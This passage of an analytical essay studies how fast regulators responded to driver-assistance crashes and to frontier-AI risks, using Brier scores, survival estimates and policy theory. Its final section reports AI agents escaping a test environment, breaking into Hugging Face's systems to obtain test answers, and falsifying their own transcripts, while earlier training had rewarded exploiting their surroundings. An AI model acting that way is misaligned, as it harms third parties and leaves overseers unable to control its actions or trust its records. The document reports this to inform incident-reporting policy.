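| Press | Tesla is "nearing" an Autopilot recall | June 2022 | None | Recall in December 2023 | No |
| Expert | NHTSA's Tesla investigations "will all be gone" | February 2025 | None | Some still open in December 2026 | No, though wrong so far |
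| Platform | Tesla will release a fully autonomous Autopilot: 18% | Before 2021 | End of 2020 | It did not | Yes: Brier score 0.03 |
| Platform | A Tesla will demonstrate full autonomy: 1% | 2021 | End of 2021 | None did | Yes: Brier score 0.0001 |
| Platform | FSD will be on sale in at least 14 EU countries: 50% | Spring 2026 | End of October 2026 | Approved in at most 12 | Yes: Brier score 0.25 |

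The vaguest predictions can look right or wrong depending on how generously one reads them. Gilboy's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* (June 2022) gave no date, and the recall came 18 months later. That prediction was right if "nearing" can mean within two years, but wrong if it means within six months. Two months earlier, Claims Journal's *Tesla Autopilot Stirs US Alarm as ‘Disaster Waiting to Happen’* (2022) reported that former safety officials wanted NHTSA to use its recall authority. The officials earn no credit as forecasters because they were urging a recall rather than predicting one. In March 2026 Electrek called the low-visibility case "exactly the kind of probe that ends in a recall", again without a date.

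### How often NHTSA met its own targets

The best evidence on official timetables comes from a 2023 audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General. The auditors randomly sampled 27 of the 69 investigations NHTSA opened in 2018 and 2019, and hand-picked eight early ones from the 31 it opened in 2021. NHTSA missed its target in 26 of the 27 and seven of the eight, or 33 of 35 overall.

| Type of investigation | Target (days) | Average days open, 2018–2019 sample | Average days open, 2021 sample |
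|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 | 617 | 296 (six cases) |
| Engineering analysis | 365 | 1,001 | 307 (one case) |
| Recall query | 120 | 488 | None sampled |
| Petition from the public | 120 | 339 | 175 (one case) |
| Audit query, into a company's compliance | 120 | 1,053 | None sampled |

NHTSA had no written target for audit queries, so the auditors applied the 120 days it used for preliminary evaluations.

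Eleven of the 27 earlier cases were still open when the auditors counted, so the final averages must be longer than these. The 2021 cases look faster, but four of the eight were also still open, and they had started more recently. The auditors' case summaries record how four of the 2021 cases ended, and the engineering analysis is not among them, so it was almost certainly still open at day 307. If so, the one apparent success in the 2021 sample was an open case that had not yet reached its target date. The auditors would also have counted when the 2021 cases were probably little more than a year old, too early for any of them to have reached 617 days.

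NHTSA's staff blamed a surge in letters from the public, slow internal reviews, extensions for manufacturers and the time it took to word petition denials tactfully. In one case, officials agreed in April 2021 to give a manufacturer more time, but the investigator did not draft the memo recording the decision until October.

The agency replied that missing internal deadlines did not show that it was failing to protect the public. It may keep a case open after a recall to check the remedy, so a late closure need not mean late action. This is a fair objection to judging safety by closing dates, but the targets were still poor forecasts. In the Autopilot case, even the recall came after the target date. The 2018–2019 averages also exceed the longer targets that NHTSA has since adopted. Its preliminary evaluations of the Williston crash, Autopilot, BlueCruise and FSD in low visibility all overran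 the targets in force at the time.

### The Brier score of an optimist

Suppose a forecaster trusted NHTSA and gave each of the 35 cases a 90% chance of meeting its target. Two met it, by the auditors' count, and 33 did not:

[2 × (0.9 − 1)² + 33 × (0.9 − 0)²] / 35 = (0.02 + 26.73) / 35 ≈ 0.76

That is about three times as bad as always answering 50%. A forecaster who gave each case a 6% chance would have done much better:

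[2 × (0.06 − 1)² + 33 × (0.06 − 0)²] / 35 = (1.77 + 0.12) / 35 ≈ 0.05

But I chose 6% with hindsight, because 2 in 35 is about 6%. No real forecaster had that number in advance.

A fairer test is to apply the rate from the first sample to the second. NHTSA met its target in one of the 27 earlier cases, or about 4%. A forecaster who gave each of the eight 2021 cases a 4% chance would score about 0.12, against 0.71 for one who said 90%. Using past cases therefore still helps without hindsight, although eight hand-picked cases are a small test. The auditors also didn't publish their figures until 2023, so a forecaster in early 2021 would have had to work from NHTSA's website, where more than half of the 13 preliminary evaluations the auditors checked lacked at least one required document.

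The 35 cases are also not independent tests. The same office handled all of them, so a staff shortage or a surge in complaints could delay many at once. A forecaster who predicted that the office would be slow got 33 cases right mostly through that one judgment.

### When Musk said regulators would approve

Elon Musk has made more dated predictions about approval than anyone else in this record. *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015) reports his December 2015 prediction that Tesla would reach complete autonomy in about two years. He expected regulators to need another year, and five years or more in some places. That put the first approvals around the end of 2018. Fifteen months earlier, he had expected the technology itself to take five or six years.

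Musk predicted that regulators would take one extra year to approve the technology once it was ready. No approval came by the end of 2018, but Tesla's cars still needed a supervising driver, so the technology was not ready. The lack of approval therefore does not show that he misjudged regulators, and nobody can score his estimate until the technology is ready.

Tesla's July 2016 plan gave a distance for worldwide approval instead of a date. Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* recounts that the company expected approval to require about 6 billion miles of driving, and that its fleet was covering just over 3 million a day. At that rate, the fleet would have reached the total in about 2,000 days, in early 2022, but it was growing and so would have got there sooner. Worldwide approval has still not come.

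In April 2019 Musk made a more specific prediction, Inverse reported. He expected that by the end of 2020 regulators in at least some jurisdictions would start approving cars that needed no attention from the driver. He was wrong, and the technology was again late too.

Musk's European predictions better show how regulators affect timing, because they concern the supervised version of FSD, which Tesla was already selling in America. In August 2022 he hoped to have it in wide release in the United States by the end of the year, and perhaps in Europe if regulators agreed. Tesla opened the beta to all North American buyers of FSD that November, without needing anyone's approval, while European drivers waited until 2026.

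Electrek's *Tesla delays FSD approval in Europe again, now expects April 10* lists the dates that passed in between: summer 2022, early 2025, February 2026 and 20 March 2026. At Davos in January 2026, Musk also said China might approve FSD in February. The Chinese government denied this within a day.

In late 2025 Tesla announced that RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority handling its European application, had "committed" to approval in February, but RDW denied it, according to Electrek's *Tesla announces expected FSD approval date in Europe, regulators deny*. RDW had agreed only to a schedule for Tesla to demonstrate that the system met the requirements. Before the April date, by contrast, RDW confirmed that the process was in its final phase, as heise online's *Tesla names new date for FSD approval in Europe* reported. By then Tesla had submitted its documents and finished its tests, including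 1.6 million km on European roads. RDW approved the system on 10 April, The Next Web (2026) reported.

A forecaster could therefore have done well by checking whether the regulator backed the company's date. The one date that held was also easier to get right because Tesla announced it only three weeks ahead. All these dates concern a single application, so the misses are closer to one long error than to several separate ones.

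Tesla's next date slipped too. In March the company anticipated "a possible EU-wide approval during the summer" (Sterling, 2026, *Tesla Expects Dutch Decision on Self-Driving Technology by April 10*). It later said a vote could come as soon as 6 October, Euronext reported. The committee of member states discussed the application at two meetings without voting, and its next meeting moved from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December (Faisal, 2026, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*). On 1 December, ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) still said only that a vote at that meeting was possible.

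Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Prior's *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (2026) counted 12 states after Italy's endorsement in November. The headline may make approval sound closer than it is, because three more small countries might not satisfy the population rule. Accepting the Dutch approval at home also doesn't commit a country to vote for it in Brussels.

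### Whether people remember only the failures

Musk's missed deadlines are famous, so a list compiled from memory would make him look worse than he is. Hudson Labs (2026), an investment-research company, offers a partial check. It graded 151 of his public predictions about Tesla, including dull ones about factories and profits. Of those he made from February 2019 to the end of 2021, 43 had a clear result by July 2026:

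| Subject | Came true on time | Did not | Share on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and robotaxis | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Everything else | 7 | 25 | 22% |

The one successful prediction about autonomy was for a limited FSD beta, which needed no approval and was only eight days away when Musk announced it. With so few cases, the gap between 9% and 22% could easily be chance. Musk's predictions about batteries and new models were usually too early as well, so he may be more responsible than regulators for the missed approval dates. The list also counts some events more than once. For example, three of the misses are successive dates for the same battery presentation.

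### What forecasting platforms asked

Almost nobody outside forecasting platforms attached a probability to a prediction about driver assistance, so scoring Musk requires guessing what probability he had in mind. In January 2021 he was "highly confident" that Tesla's cars would drive more reliably than a human that year. He scores 0.81 if that meant 90% and 0.36 if it meant 60%.

The platforms supply real probabilities, but they have had few questions about driver assistance, and most of those concern what Tesla would build. On Metaculus, where users forecast without betting money, *Will Tesla roll out the fully autonomous autopilot feature before 2021?* drew 127 forecasters, whose median was 18%. A similar question from May 2021, *Will a Tesla car demonstrate fully autonomous capability* (tdevassal, 2021), drew 122 forecasters, who ended at 1%. The forecasters were right both times and much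 less optimistic than Musk. However, the second question closed two months before its deadline, and late forecasts are easier.

Polymarket traders bet real money, and the price of a contract serves as a probability. Sherwood News reported that by one Tesla earnings call in 2025, traders' odds that the company would release unsupervised FSD that year had fallen to their lowest point. Tesla did not release it to private owners that year.

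A bet on Tesla's robotaxi service shows how much the terms matter. Musk had promised a launch in Austin in June 2025, and Tesla began carrying passengers on 22 June. But the bet excluded invitation-only services, and Tesla was accepting only invited riders. On the last day of the month, traders gave a June launch a 2% chance, according to Hetzner (2025), in *Tesla’s robotaxi service launched last week*. Musk could reasonably say that he had kept his date, but people who had bet on him stood to lose their money, including one account that had bought 420,000 shares at about 12 cents each.

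Two questions come closer to regulation. The first, from Polymarket, was whether Tesla would issue a new recall between 13 December 2023 and 30 June 2024. Late trades, as copied by Struct, implied a chance near 97%. But any recall would have counted, including one for a door or a seat belt, so we can learn little about driver assistance from the price.

The other is Manifold's *When will Tesla FSD (supervised) be widely available in the EU?*, on a site that uses play money. To count, FSD had to be on normal sale in at least 14 member states. In spring 2026, traders put the chance of that at 5% before May, 31% before July, 42% before September and 50% before November. All four deadlines passed without it, for an average Brier score of 0.13. That is better than answering 50% every time, but only four people traded, and a single delay decided all four results. The same traders put the chance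 at 55% before January 2027, which is still unsettled.

### Which way the errors ran

Nearly all the dates given by companies, Congress and NHTSA were too early. The clearest exception is the EU's distraction-warning rule, which took effect on the date the 2019 law had set for carmakers' duties to begin. The impaired-driving deadline depended on NHTSA writing a rule first. Dates may hold better when no further official decision is needed, but one European rule is weak evidence for this. Officials can also move a date they have already set, as NHTSA has proposed to do by giving carmakers two more years to meet its emergency-braking standard.

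Experts instead erred by expecting too dramatic a change. Some thought in 2016 that a death might bring a crackdown, and some thought in 2025 that the Tesla investigations would disappear. These predictions were opposites, but NHTSA mostly carried on as before in both cases. The platform forecasters tended to predict that nothing would happen, and they scored well, though on questions where nothing happened.

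Always predicting delay would have been right for most rows of the table, but the table contains only events that somebody predicted. It leaves out official actions that came as a surprise, such as California's suspension of Cruise's permits 22 days after a crash, where predicting delay would have been wrong.

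## How long each response took and what set it off

It is safe to forecast that regulators will respond late to driver assistance, but the forecast is only useful for planning if it includes a number of days. The table below gives the days between each pair of dates. A plus sign means the second step was not known to have happened by 6 December 2026, so the final lag will be longer.

| Lag | Case | Start | End | Days |
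|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash to investigation | Williston | 7 May 2016 | 28 June 2016 | 52 |
| | Emergency scenes, from the earliest crash | 22 January 2018 | 13 August 2021 | 1,299 |
| | FSD in low visibility, from the fatal crash | 28 November 2023 | 17 October 2024 | 324 |
| | BlueCruise, from San Antonio | 24 February 2024 | 25 April 2024 | 61 |
| Investigation to upgrade | Autopilot | 13 August 2021 | 8 June 2022 | 299 |
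| | BlueCruise | 25 April 2024 | 17 January 2025 | 267 |
| | FSD in low visibility | 17 October 2024 | 18 March 2026 | 517 |
| | FSD traffic violations | 7 October 2025 | Open | 425+ |
| Upgrade to recall | Autopilot | 8 June 2022 | 12 December 2023 | 552 |
| | BlueCruise | 17 January 2025 | Open | 688+ |
| | FSD in low visibility | 18 March 2026 | Open | 263+ |
| Crash to NTSB report | Williston | 7 May 2016 | 12 September 2017 | 493 |
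| | Mountain View | 23 March 2018 | February 2020 | About 700 |
| | San Antonio | 24 February 2024 | 31 March 2026 | 766 |
| Recommendation to rule | Crash reporting | 12 September 2017 | 29 June 2021 | 1,386 |
| | Data recording | 12 September 2017 | Open | 3,372+ |
| | Driver monitoring | February 2020 | Open | About 2,480+ |
| Law to application | EU distraction warning, new models | November 2019 | July 2024 | About 1,700 |
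| | US impaired-driving technology | 15 November 2021 | Open | 1,847+ |

The crash-reporting row makes NHTSA's response look better than it was, because the agency's 2021 order met only part of the NTSB's recommendation. The NTSB has closed its data-recording recommendation, classifying NHTSA's response as unacceptable, but the lag is still growing because NHTSA has yet to issue a data-recording rule.

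### Where the days go

The starting point can affect the measured response time more than anything officials do, and not only in the emergency-scene case. For FSD in low visibility, Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA 212 days after it happened, and NHTSA opened its case 112 days after that. A forecaster predicting NHTSA's speed should count from the report.

NHTSA's own dates also need checking. The first page of NHTSA's (2021) letter demanding information about Autopilot is dated 19 April 2020, but the later pages and the signature are dated 2021. Using the wrong year would make the agency's first response look a year faster. The letter and the form that opened the investigation in August 2021 also give dates 23 days apart for the same crash in West Bridgewater, Massachusetts.

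Some of the delay comes from questions and answers. In the traffic-violation case, Tesla received NHTSA's questions 57 days after the case opened and had until 19 January 2026 to reply. NHTSA (2026) then extended the deadline to 23 February for at least two of the answers. Tesla said it was answering three large requests at once and still had 8,313 records to check by hand. Those answers were therefore due 139 days after the case opened, longer than the 120 days NHTSA once allowed for the entire stage. Work on a case can also continue without public steps. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that the agency and Tesla had held a series of meetings about the traffic violations.

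### A Kaplan–Meier estimate by hand

In symbols, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of cases still open after *t* days is

S(*t*) = the product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over every time up to *t* at which a case ends

Here *n* is the number of cases still open and under observation just before that time, and *d* is the number that end then. Each factor is the share of those *n* cases that do not end then.

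NHTSA has opened seven preliminary evaluations of driver assistance that have known dates. Counting either an upgrade or a closure as an ending gives this calculation:

| Day | What happened | *n* | 1 − *d*/*n* | S(*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 | Williston case closed | 7 | 6/7 | 0.86 |
| 267 | BlueCruise upgraded | 6 | 5/6 | 0.71 |
| 299 | Autopilot upgraded | 5 | 4/5 | 0.57 |
| 425 | FSD traffic violations still open | 4 | No change | 0.57 |
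| 452 | Remote summoning closed | 3 | 2/3 | 0.38 |
| 517 | FSD in low visibility upgraded | 2 | 1/2 | 0.19 |
| 1,594 | Unexpected braking closed | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The traffic-violation case drops out of the count on day 425. It has not ended, so the estimate stays at 0.57, but later estimates rest on only three cases. The median is day 452, the first day on which S(*t*) falls to 0.5 or below.

Leaving out the open case would shorten the estimated response time. The six finished cases have a median of about 376 days and an average of 556 days, compared with 598 days from the full curve.

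The error was much larger when more cases were open. On 1 January 2026, only three of the seven cases had finished, after an average of 257 days (205, 267 and 299). A forecaster using that average would have expected the traffic-violation case to end around 21 June 2026. It was still open in December, and the three cases that ended in 2026 had taken 452, 517 and 1,594 days. A Kaplan–Meier curve calculated on 1 January would have stayed at 0.50 from day 299 onwards, indicating that half of such cases might last much longer.

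The curve can also update the forecast for a case that has already been open a long time. It implies that one in three cases that get past day 425 will still be open after day 517. That gives the traffic-violation case a two-in-three chance of ending by 8 March 2027, but this estimate is based on three cases.

These estimates are very uncertain because the sample is so small. Four of the seven cases were still open after 299 days, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 18% to 90%. After day 517, the curve is based only on the braking case. Six of the seven cases concern Tesla, so they provide little evidence about other makers. The list may also be incomplete, since NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending in March 2026 and the list includes only one.

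The method also counts a case as finished whether NHTSA upgraded it or closed it without a recall, and the six finished cases split evenly between the two. The curve therefore estimates how long NHTSA takes to decide, and a forecaster needs a separate probability for what it will decide.

### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that problems often "need a little push" before officials notice them. He called this push a focusing event, which might be a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience.

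In Kingdon's account, a policy needs more than attention. He described three streams that mostly run separately: problems that people want solved, solutions that specialists have already worked out, and politics, including elections and changes of government. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens briefly, and people who have been waiting with a solution can push it through.

In 1997 Thomas Birkland, who studies how disasters affect policy, proposed a definition of a potential focusing event that was meant to be testable. The event must be sudden, relatively rare, and either harmful or revealing of a risk of greater harm. The harm must fall on a particular place or group, and officials and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland (2018) argues that Kingdon's original idea was too broad. He accepts that an event gives advocates better arguments, but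 thinks it "deserves careful consideration" whether the event therefore speeds up policies that address the real problem, appealing as that idea is.

The Williston crash fails the last part of Birkland's test. NHTSA opened its case two days before Tesla disclosed the death, so public outrage over Autopilot can't have caused the investigation. NHTSA wrote on the opening form, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2016), that Tesla had told it about a fatal crash with Autopilot on, and that this called for an examination of the design.

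Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes a different theory, by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, that policy can stagnate for long periods under a "policy monopoly", in which a stable group controls both how people define an issue and who takes part in deciding it. The theory partly fits NHTSA, which treated inattention mainly as the driver's failure in 2017 and as a possible design fault by 2022. But the same agency was in charge throughout, so the change didn't require an outside group to join the decision-making.

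### What set off an investigation and what did not

If the next table listed only crashes that led to investigations, almost any feature of those crashes would look like a reason for the investigation. The table therefore also includes events after which NHTSA opened no defect investigation.

| Event | Deaths | What stood out | Defect investigation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, May 2016 | 1 | First American death tied to Autopilot | Yes |
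| Mountain View, March 2018 | 1 | Autopilot steered the car out of its lane | No |
| Delray Beach, March 2019 | 1 | Close repeat of Williston | No |
| Key Largo, April 2019 | 1 | The victim was a bystander, aged 22 | No |
| Emergency scenes, 2018–2021 | 1 | 11 similar crashes | Yes |
| Braking complaints, by February 2022 | 0 | 354 complaints, no crashes | Yes |
| San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024 | 3 | Two similar crashes in eight days | Yes |
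| FSD in low visibility, by October 2024 | 1 | Four similar crashes | Yes |
| Remote summoning, by January 2025 | 0 | Four low-speed collisions | Yes |
| FSD traffic violations, by October 2025 | 0 | 58 similar incidents | Yes |
| Katy, Texas, June 2026 | 1 | The victim was at home, aged 76 | None known |
| Route 55, New Jersey, 2026 | 1 | The victim was a school board member | None known |

**A single death** is a poor predictor of a defect investigation. At least five fatal crashes had involved Autopilot before August 2021, including one at an emergency scene, but only the Williston crash led to an investigation by itself. NHTSA also opened three cases in which it had counted no deaths. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia entry on focusing events, cautions that these events work differently at different times and in different policy areas.

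**A cluster of similar failures** is a better predictor of an investigation. Six of the seven investigations, all except Williston, followed several reports of the same kind of failure, since a defect is a fault that recurs and NHTSA looks for patterns. But no set number of crashes triggers an investigation. Two were enough for BlueCruise, while the second crash into the side of a crossing truck, at Delray Beach, did not lead to one. Five of the 11 emergency-scene crashes had happened by late January 2020, and NHTSA waited another 453 days before sending Tesla the April 2021 letter.

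Having a sympathetic victim made little visible difference to NHTSA's response. Nearly two years after the crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon, the bystander in Key Largo, NHTSA's letter listed it as one of five "inattentive driver incidents". Her death mattered far more in court, where a jury could respond to one family's loss. NHTSA also investigated BlueCruise even though the man killed in San Antonio had probably been drunk when his car stopped on the highway. Emergency workers may have attracted more sympathy than other victims, but crashes involving them also formed the largest cluster, so the effect of sympathy can't be separated from the effect of the number of crashes.

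The Route 55 case shows why the most recent rows remain uncertain. Lambert identified the victim as Phillip Eastman in an article published 52 days before 6 December 2026, which is as long as NHTSA took to open a case after Williston. The three further deaths that Hill and Parkinson reported came to light later still. Counting these crashes as having triggered no action would repeat the mistake of ignoring open cases.

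**New data** became important after companies had to report crashes. NHTSA's more recent forms include an entry for what prompted the case:

- The agency opened the BlueCruise and low-visibility cases because of reports under its general order.
- It opened the traffic-violation case because of those reports, owners' complaints and news stories.
- It opened the braking and summoning cases because of owners' complaints.

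However, the general order did not prompt the emergency-scene investigation. NHTSA's letter of April 2021, sent 71 days before the order, already listed eight of the 11 crashes, apparently including one in Arizona that the agency later dated differently. More data also does not necessarily lead to stronger action. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) opened an investigation based on 354 complaints. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed it on 29 June 2026, after the agency had counted about 25,900 incidents but no crashes. By contrast, NHTSA upgraded the low-visibility case with only nine crashes, one of them fatal.

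**A change of government** fits well with the timing of the general order and other NHTSA actions in 2021. NHTSA wrote to Tesla 89 days after Joe Biden took office and opened the Autopilot investigation after 205 days. Of the seven preliminary evaluations, one began under Barack Obama, none during Donald Trump's first term, five under Biden and one so far in Trump's second term.

Biden's total is an imperfect test, because carmakers had sold many more Level 2 cars by then and NHTSA had better data. Two of the emergency-scene crashes had also happened in the seven weeks before the April letter. The slower pace since January 2025 could easily be chance. At Biden's rate of five cases in four years, one would expect about 2.3 in the 685 days to 6 December 2026. If cases arise at random, the chance of seeing one or none is about one in three.

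**A legal power already in place** helps explain how quickly officials can move once they decide to. NHTSA used existing law to demand Tesla's records in April 2021, while stating that it was not opening a formal investigation. The rules on driver monitoring, data recording and impaired driving each required a new standard, and NHTSA has finished none of them. Existing powers can't explain when NHTSA acts, because it claimed the same powers throughout.

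Kingdon's theory combines several of these explanations and fits the general order well. The crashes supplied the problem, the NTSB's 2017 recommendation of compulsory reporting supplied the policy, and a new government supplied the politics. But the theory is easier to apply afterwards than beforehand. In March 2018 Congress had a self-driving bill ready and a death in Tempe had just drawn attention to the subject, so a forecaster could reasonably have seen an open window. The bill died. One can say the politics weren't ready, but only by inferring it from the bill's failure.

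Simon MacDougall, a privacy and AI strategist at the data company ZoomInfo, told a conference that "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation" (Bracy, 2026, *AI risks are here*). He thought timing, public pressure, media reaction and the way shocks combine also mattered. The car cases support his point about size, since 354 complaints that involved no crash led to an investigation and the death in Key Largo did not. But forecasters would need to know how much each factor matters before they could use his list.

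Some triggers are planned events. NHTSA opened its inquiry into the driverless Cybercab on the day Tesla put it into service, though no crash had occurred. A forecaster could have watched for that date, but no one can know the date of a crash in advance.

### First response, binding change and safety

An agency can respond to a crash within days without changing what a company must do. The next table therefore shows both the time from the crash to a regulator's first known step and the time from the crash to the first binding change.

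| Event | First known step | Binding change |
|---|---|---|
| Williston | Investigation after 52 days | None from that case |
| Emergency scenes, from the earliest crash | Letter to Tesla after 1,183 days | Recall after 2,150 days |
| San Antonio | Investigation after 61 days | None after 1,016 days |
| Katy, Texas | Special crash investigation after 3 days | None after 170 days |
| Xiaomi crash in China | Ministry summoned carmakers after 18 days | Draft standard after 172 days, due to apply from 2027 |
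| Cruise crash in San Francisco (driverless) | Permits suspended after 22 days | The same step |

A quick first step is a poor predictor of whether a binding change will follow. The three-day response in Katy is the fastest in the table, but it committed NHTSA only to studying the crash. Officials were very slow to start in the emergency-scene case, yet it is the only American Level 2 case in the table that ended in a recall.

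Companies can change their software faster than regulators can require changes. Tesla released the first two of its six summoning updates nine days after NHTSA opened that case, according to NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026). The investigation may have sped up the release, but Tesla may also have been working on the updates already. In its April 2021 letter, months before any formal case existed, NHTSA noted that Tesla was preparing better detection of emergency vehicles.

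Even a binding change is not evidence that crashes fell. Nearly every car in the Autopilot recall has the new software, but Tesla's answers about the remedy are confidential, and NHTSA has not published crash rates from before and after the update.

The monthly mileage figures that NHTSA demanded from Tesla in July 2026 could help the agency assess later FSD updates. But they begin in July 2024, seven months after the Autopilot recall, so mileage data from before the recall is still missing. Forecasters can therefore score predictions about whether and when the recall would happen, but not yet predictions that it would make people safer.

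## 2023 to 2026: how rules for frontier AI have come about so far

Legislators wrote most of the rules for frontier AI because of arguments about future risk, before AI agents began breaking into other companies' computers in 2026. With driver assistance, by contrast, the crashes came first, and the United States still has few rules. Governments responded to the AI break-ins with investigations, orders and proposals, but by early December the break-ins had not led any government to put a new safety duty on frontier developers.

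| Measure | Final approval | Applies from | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 2024 | August 2025 | The release of ChatGPT |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | A veto, then an expert report on future risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Argument about future risk |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The other states' laws |
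| EU ban on "nudification" apps | July 2026 | December 2026 | Probably a scandal over sexualized images |

The earliest trigger was OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Leicht (2024) recalls in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that groups worried about frontier AI thought a policy window had opened. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. NHTSA's crash-reporting order stayed in force through the same change of president.

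### The bill California vetoed

California's legislature passed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in August 2024. KQED reported that the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Wiener told the station that people were already attempting such harms and that AI could make them easier. Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening against the bill, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

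Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (thezvi), he asked whether a law should select models by the cost and amount of computation needed to develop them or by the risks they actually pose. That can't be the whole explanation, because SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, also selects models by computation, covering those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The two bills differed more in what they required. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators had given up safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying.

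### How three states passed laws without an accident

In the month of the veto, Newsom asked three experts to prepare a report on governing AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that policymakers should consider simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies as well as harm that has already happened. They also recommended a system for reporting harmful events, since even perfectly designed policies can't prevent all of them.

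The final report came out on 17 June 2025. Twenty-two days later, Wiener used its recommendations to expand SB 53, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill 104 days after the report. The veto, rather than an accident, had created demand for an alternative, and the experts supplied one that the governor himself had commissioned.

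SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million will have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either law by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. The state's governor signed it in July 2026, the month of the best-known AI break-in, but legislators had probably passed it before anyone knew about the break-in, since their regular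 session normally ends in May.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, credits SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws. For New York, this is truer of the final text than of the original bill, which the legislature passed before California passed SB 53. Forecasters should therefore not count the three laws as independent decisions to regulate.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

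In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could turn known software bugs into working attacks. The test had about 900 tasks, and OpenAI had removed the models' usual safeguards for it. Instead of solving the tasks, the models escaped from the test environment and looked for the answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Of the roughly 1,200 agents involved, about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, also took part.

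| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 9 July | An agent escapes from OpenAI's test environment |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by autonomous agents |
| About 20 July | The two companies discuss the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits that its models did it |

CTech, citing Reuters, attributed some of the delay to OpenAI being slow to realize that its own agent was responsible. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 11 July, but a forecaster measuring how fast officials reacted should start from 21 July, the first day officials could have known which company to question.

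Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that during an earlier training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed. Some received rewards when this worked, which OpenAI says can reinforce the behavior.

### Why nobody had to report it in California

California officials said the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho. The law has four triggers, which Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out in full:

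| Trigger | How it applies to Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm | Far below the law's level of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured | Control was lost, but there was no known injury |
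| A model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and so shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Some agents falsified their own transcripts, but whether this raised the risk enough is a matter of judgment |

The last trigger is the only one that does not require harm. The Institute for Law & AI argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* and accompanying recommendations that developers can't apply it with confidence. It is also unclear whether the internal model was trained with enough computation to fall under the law.

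New York's final RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, but it adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, so an identical break-in in January 2027 would probably not trigger the deadline. For forecasting the number of reports under these laws, that definition matters more than the deadlines.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. The company wanted the framework to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

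LawAI would require reports of events that anyone can observe, such as an autonomous cyberattack by a model, whether or not they do harm. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, also calls for reports of near misses and independent investigations of serious cases. The 2026 incidents strengthen its argument because they came to light through researchers, government testers, the companies that were attacked and voluntary disclosures by AI firms. Wider definitions would bring in more reports of little value, a problem NHTSA cited when it narrowed its own order. But a law can't give officials much early warning if it doesn't cover an attack by hundreds of agents.

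The case for SB 53 is that it was meant as a first step. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Pho reported that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill.

### Europe's duty to report

OpenAI did notify the European Union. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay", but it doesn't set a number of days. Article 73, which covers AI systems rather than the underlying models, allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

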